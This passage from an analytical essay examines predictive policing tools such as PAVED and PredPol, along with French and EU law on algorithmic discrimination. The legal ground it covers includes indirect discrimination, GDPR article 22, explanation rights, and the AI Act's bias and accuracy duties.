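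France had tried only the first kind on any scale. The government's open data team developed PredVol, which forecast car thefts in the Oise department, north of Paris, in 2016. The gendarmerie, the military force that polices mostly rural areas, built its own program, PAVED, to forecast burglaries and vehicle crime. PAVED combined seven years of police records with public social and economic statistics, and was based on the assumption that a crime in one place makes another nearby more likely. Officers received a map coloured from blue to red. The gendarmerie tested the program in 11 of France's 101 departments between late 2017 and early 2019 (Lecorps and Tissandier, 2023, *PAVED with good intentions ?*).

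Citing a study by the ministry's researchers, Gindre and Chambon report that both programs mostly reproduced what gendarmes already knew and did not locate hotspots precisely. They attribute this partly to a lack of varied data. The gendarmerie put PAVED on hold in 2019, shortly before a planned national launch.

Castets-Renard found the same weakness in PredPol, an American product that divides a city into cells and forecasts crime in each with models borrowed from seismology. She examined it in a 2019 chapter she wrote alone, *Human Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Predictive Policing*. Most studies found that it pointed to the areas with the most crime in the past, which experienced officers could have named. Police in Kent, England, adopted it in 2013 and dropped it in 2018 after finding it difficult to prove that it reduced crime.

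Castets-Renard argues that PredPol discriminates, in part because some of its records date from years when American police stopped and searched black and Latino people under policies that she describes as discriminatory and ultimately unconstitutional. PredPol also concentrates on burglary, car theft and similar offences. In her view this choice is not socially neutral, because a map of white-collar crime would send officers to different districts.

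The chapter then concludes, more generously, that the tool is no more biased than the police data it uses. This is doubtful for offences the police discover themselves. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, but past patrols recorded 60 in one and 40 in the other. If the tool sends the next patrols to the first district, they will record more offences there and the gap will widen. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 with PredPol's published method and drug records from Oakland, California. The tool would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey estimates suggested similar drug use in both groups.

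Castets-Renard recommends addressing such risks with ethical norms and an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured examination of how a system could affect people's rights. Her account of PredPol suggests that outsiders would find such an assessment hard to carry out. The company's patent describes the maps and the flow of data but not the predictive algorithm, which is a trade secret. A patent held by Palantir, another American supplier, does not state the expected quality of its forecasts. An assessor would need the algorithm, the expected quality of the forecasts and records of where the patrols went.

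La Quadrature du Net had the same difficulty in France. From 2022 it asked the Interior Ministry, local authorities and the CNIL for impact studies, correspondence and source code, but very few requests succeeded. Its report, which follows a French version from January 2024, covers six systems. Besides PredVol and PAVED, they include a tool that Paris police use to score places by features such as bars, metro stations and street lighting, and Smart Police, which its maker says it has sold to more than 350 municipal forces. La Quadrature du Net concludes that these systems have little or no effect on crime, increase surveillance of people who already suffer discrimination, and should be banned.

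The failed requests are strong evidence of opacity. The evidence for discrimination is more indirect. The report points out that the density of fast-food restaurants or public housing can indicate the income of an area's residents, and that feedback can reinforce past policing. But PredVol forecast car thefts, and victims report more than 90% of those to the police, so the records depend much less on where officers patrol than drug records do. Testing properly for discrimination would require counting, by group, the people officers stopped because of a forecast, but French police keep no general record of the ethnic origin of the people they stop.

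## What the law says, and how far fairness measures fit it

Two bodies of French law deal with discrimination. The penal code punishes people and companies that discriminate. Equality law, much of which comes from European directives, lets victims seek compensation or an order to stop the discrimination. The October 2018 preprint by Besse and colleagues focused on the penal code, and so made French law look less open to statistical evidence than it is.

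Article 225-1 of the French penal code defines discrimination as any distinction between people on one of more than twenty grounds, including sex, origin, age, health, surname and place of residence. Under article 225-2, anyone who refuses a service or a job on such a ground risks three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. Because place of residence is on the list, a credit score that marks applicants down for their address might break this law even without proof that address is a proxy for origin. Castets-Renard and Besse don't pursue this possibility.

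Castets-Renard and Besse are more concerned with proof. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove both the discrimination and the intent behind it. Both are hard to show when an algorithm has learned its decision rule from data. An applicant turned down by a bank, for example, sees only the refusal, and the bank's analysts may have wanted only accurate forecasts.

Situation testing helps when a human makes the decision. Campaign groups such as SOS Racisme have used it to expose discrimination. But testers must hide their purpose, which conflicts with the principle that parties must gather evidence with *loyauté*. In June 2002, in a case about the Pym's nightclub in Tours, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held that criminal judges could not exclude such evidence for that reason alone. Parliament later confirmed this in article 225-3-1 of the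 Penal Code, under which the offence exists even if the victim applied only to demonstrate the discrimination.

Besse (2021), in *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA*, described the limits of the method, which can prove direct discrimination against a real applicant. Researchers have extended it to surveys that send out many invented applications, but these are expensive and don't represent a company's hiring across all its posts. The French labour ministry's surveys have not led to prosecutions, and the government caused a public row in January 2020 when it named companies that had done badly. The computerised version, the swap test, is even less effective on learned rules.

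### Indirect discrimination

The preprint claims that French law, and even European law, recognises only individual cases of discrimination. This was already wrong in 2018. The EU directives of 2000 on race and on employment, and the 2006 directive on sex equality at work, all prohibit indirect discrimination, which France's Law 2008-496 defines in almost the same way. Under these laws, a neutral-looking rule is unlawful, whatever the intention behind it, if it is liable to put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

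European judges had also accepted group statistics as evidence. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Czech Republic for sending Roma children to special schools. In the city of Ostrava, Roma made up about 2% of primary pupils but more than half of those in special schools. The court held that such figures could establish a presumption of indirect discrimination without proof of intent.

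France introduced group actions for discrimination in November 2016, and a law of April 2025 merged these with its other kinds of group action. They allow unions and associations to sue on behalf of several people harmed by the same discrimination. This makes it cheaper to go to court, but the procedure doesn't define how unequal outcomes must be to count as discrimination.

In 2021, Besse quoted the 2008 law and wrote that it mentions discrimination against groups but does not explain how to establish it. His slides for a labour ministry conference, *Risques discriminatoires des algorithmes impliqués dans des systèmes d'IA* (Besse, 2022), were harsher, summing up the law on algorithmic discrimination as strict but inapplicable.

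A decision of October 2025 suggests that this verdict was too pessimistic. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics overwhelmingly to men and adverts for nursery teachers overwhelmingly to women. Two French women's organisations took the results to the Defender of Rights, the public authority that handles discrimination complaints. The Defender found that the system discriminated indirectly by sex. The organisations did not need to identify a woman who had missed a job or have access to Facebook's code. However, the Defender can only make recommendations, and Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the finding. The case was also unusually easy to test from outside, because Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of their audience by sex, while a bank gives its applicants no comparable data.

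The preprint's statement that victims must prove discrimination is also true only in the criminal courts. Under the 2008 law, a claimant in a civil or administrative case must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then justify the treatment or show that it was not discriminatory. Neither of the statistical tests discussed earlier fits this arrangement. One starts from a presumption of disparate impact and the other requires proof from the complainant, whereas in a civil court the burden starts with the complainant and may then shift to the company. A low disparate impact ratio could help to shift it, as could other facts.

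### Why the law does not pick a measure

The directives don't specify how large a "particular disadvantage" must be. In the Seymour-Smith case of 1999, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years.

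The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths threshold. But the ratio of the rates of failing the condition, 22.6% for men and 31.1% for women, is 0.73. The court adopted neither calculation as a test. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the disparity large enough to matter, but upheld the rule because the government had justified it.

Even in the United States, 0.8 is not a firm boundary. Under the federal guidelines of 1978, which Besse quotes, a smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. France has no such guidelines. In his 2022 article on statistical tools for compliance, Besse found only a 2012 guide by the CNIL and the Defender of Rights, which encourages personnel departments to keep tables from which anyone could easily calculate the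 ratio.

More fundamentally, no single number can settle a case because a disparity can be justified. Suppose a bank's ratio is 0.7 because it requires a certain income and women earn less on average. The bank could argue that income predicts repayment. A court would then ask whether it does, and whether another rule could serve the same purpose with less disadvantage to women. Accuracy matters legally as well as ethically, because a criterion that predicts badly is hard to defend as appropriate.

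Besse's census results show how such an argument might go. The random forest was more accurate than logistic regression and less unequal, so a bank that used logistic regression would have trouble arguing that accuracy required the greater inequality. The bank could reply that it needed a model it could explain to customers. One cannot tell from the ratio or its confidence interval whether that reason is good enough.

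The law also limits how a company can correct a disparity. Besse's lower cut-off for women, for example, treats applicants differently because of their sex. The Court of Justice took a strict view of such treatment in the 2011 Test-Achats case, striking down an exemption that let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. The directive on sex equality in goods and services does permit measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, so the lower cut-off might be lawful, but a bank could not count on it. Besse noted in his 2022 slides that corrections of this kind have no legal framework. Methods that apply the same rule to everyone, such as choosing a model with less unequal results, carry less legal risk.

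### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

A person who cannot prove discrimination may still be able to challenge how a company reached its decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

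Besse and colleagues argue that these exceptions substantially weaken the rule, because loans and housing usually involve a contract and people readily click to consent online without understanding what they are accepting. They also point out that French law had contained a similar prohibition since 1978, which companies often ignored without punishment. But they read the contract exception too broadly, since it applies only when the automated decision is necessary for the contract.

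The Court of Justice later strengthened article 22 in a 2023 ruling against the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This closes a loophole in which one company calculates the score and another adds a token human signature.

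France went further than the GDPR for public administration. Under Law 2018-493 of June 2018, an authority may take an individual decision by algorithm alone only if it uses no sensitive data and people can appeal. It must mention the algorithm in the decision, which is otherwise void, and must be able to explain in detail and in intelligible form how it applied the algorithm to the person. An earlier decree lists what people can ask for:

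- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it used and their sources
- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person's case
- the operations it carried out.

The law is even stricter with courts. When a decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, a judge cannot base it on automated processing designed to evaluate that person's personality. This appears to rule out relying on a score like COMPAS.

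The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld these provisions on 12 June 2018 but set two limits. An authority cannot rely solely on an algorithm whose principles it has to keep secret, or on one that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The second limit still allows some machine learning. An authority could train a model on past cases, check it, freeze it and repeat the process a year later, but it could not let the model update itself unchecked after every case. The duty to explain each decision in detail is probably the greater obstacle to complex models, and Besse thought in 2021 that nobody could apply the decree's list to them.

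Besse and colleagues call a decision *interpretable* if someone can trace how the values of known characteristics led to it. They call it merely *explainable* if someone can identify which characteristics mattered most, and perhaps how much, but not how they combined. A logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a visible weight, is interpretable, and so is a small decision tree. A random forest is at best explainable. An analyst can shuffle the incomes in a test file and measure how much accuracy falls. This shows that income matters, but not why the bank refused a particular applicant.

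Castets-Renard and Besse describe LIME, a program that helps explain an individual decision by approximating a complex model near that person's file with a simple weighted sum. Their example comes from LIME's inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, who used it to show that an image classifier had labelled a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the background. They had deliberately chosen training photographs that would produce this mistake, so the example shows what LIME can detect but not how often such mistakes occur. Castets-Renard and Besse also suggest telling a refused applicant what would have changed the result, such as the income needed for the loan.

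The Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. The authors had written in 2018 that the GDPR provided only very general information, detached from a person's own situation, and that the law hardly seemed to deal with opaque models. The ruling makes both points out of date. But such an explanation is of limited use against indirect discrimination, because a woman may learn that she needed €300 more a month without learning that the rule excludes far more women than men.

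### From charters to binding rules

In 2018 Castets-Renard and Besse were reluctant to ask for new laws. The French and European rules were only months old, research on fair algorithms had existed for two or three years, and they doubted that one set of rules could suit both medicine and marketing. They made one exception, suggesting that the law might require an algorithm's users to publish its error rate, just as polling institutes have to publish their margins of uncertainty. Otherwise they looked to codes of conduct, including Cathy O'Neil's idea of a Hippocratic oath for data scientists, and to independent audits that would award a label for fair use of data. They named O'Neil's company ORCAA and the start-up Maathics as firms offering such audits.

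An error rate would help a customer decide how much to trust a score, but it would be of little help in detecting discrimination. COMPAS had similar overall error rates for black and white defendants but very different false positive rates. A label would depend on what the auditor could see and who was paying, and Castets-Renard and Besse did not propose a standard for awarding one. They doubted that the CNIL, the courts or other public regulators had the means to check.

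Besse soon lost confidence in voluntary measures. In 2021 he wrote that people would trust legal protection more than companies' good intentions, and in his 2022 slides he advised trusting the law rather than ethics. In his 2022 article he argued that repeated penalties against the largest technology companies, notably for abusing their dominant position, proved that charters were useless. The penalties show that charters did not prevent those abuses, but they are weaker evidence about whether a code of conduct could help a bank's analysts check a credit model.

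By then the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, which treats AI systems rather like products that need a safety certificate. Castets-Renard and Besse analysed the draft in *Responsabilité ex ante de l'AI Act* (2022), a chapter in a book that Castets-Renard edited with the lawyer Jessica Eynard. According to Besse's summary, the chapter examines how the draft combines self-regulation, certification and technical standards to define compliance, particularly with fundamental rights. "Ex ante" means that providers have to show compliance before they sell or use a system, whereas discrimination law usually applies after someone has been harmed.

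Besse's own article was a practical guide to the same draft. He recommended that designers report, with confidence intervals, the disparate impact ratio, the ratio of the groups' overall error rates, and the ratios of their false positive and false negative rates. He welcomed the requirement to document data and performance because it obliged companies to show what they had done about bias. He mainly criticised the draft for neither specifying how to measure discrimination nor requiring anyone to reduce it. It also directed information to the organisation using a system, such as a bank, and gave the bank's customers almost none. Most systems that affected people's jobs or credit needed only the provider's own declaration, whereas lifts needed outside certification.

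### What the AI Act now requires

The final Act, adopted in 2024, addresses some of these criticisms. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and several other uses as high-risk. Under article 10, their providers must examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The draft Besse read did not include the duty to take these measures. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups. If a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must limit the risk that biased results feed back into later decisions.

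This comes close to the error rates the authors wanted in 2018, but the figures go to the organisation using the system, not to the public. People affected by certain high-risk decisions gain a right to an explanation from that organisation. Public bodies, and banks that score individuals, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system, much like the discrimination impact assessment in the Villani report. Most providers of hiring and credit systems still certify their own systems.

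The Act sets no minimum ratio and doesn't specify whether to use statistical parity or equal error rates. European technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail, and a provider that follows the official ones will be presumed to comply with the Act. Standards committees may therefore influence the choice of measure more than judges do. But complying with the Act would not settle a discrimination claim, because equality law still applies separately.

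Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the standards were late. For hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). At the end of 2026, banks therefore do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on bias and accuracy for their credit scores.

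The same amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes voluntary checks for bias easier. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. A new article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The article does not oblige these newly included organisations to check for bias. Lawmakers intended it to apply before the high-risk duties so that providers could prepare.

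Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. The organisation must also delete the data it processed once it has corrected the bias, which could make it harder to repeat an audit after the model or the applicants change.

Sex is not one of the GDPR's specially protected categories, so a bank never needed this permission to compare women with men. The permission matters mainly for characteristics such as ethnic origin, on which France has its own restriction. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that diversity studies could use objective data but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. It is uncertain how that ruling would affect a French company that wanted to record its applicants' ethnic origin to audit a model under article 4a.
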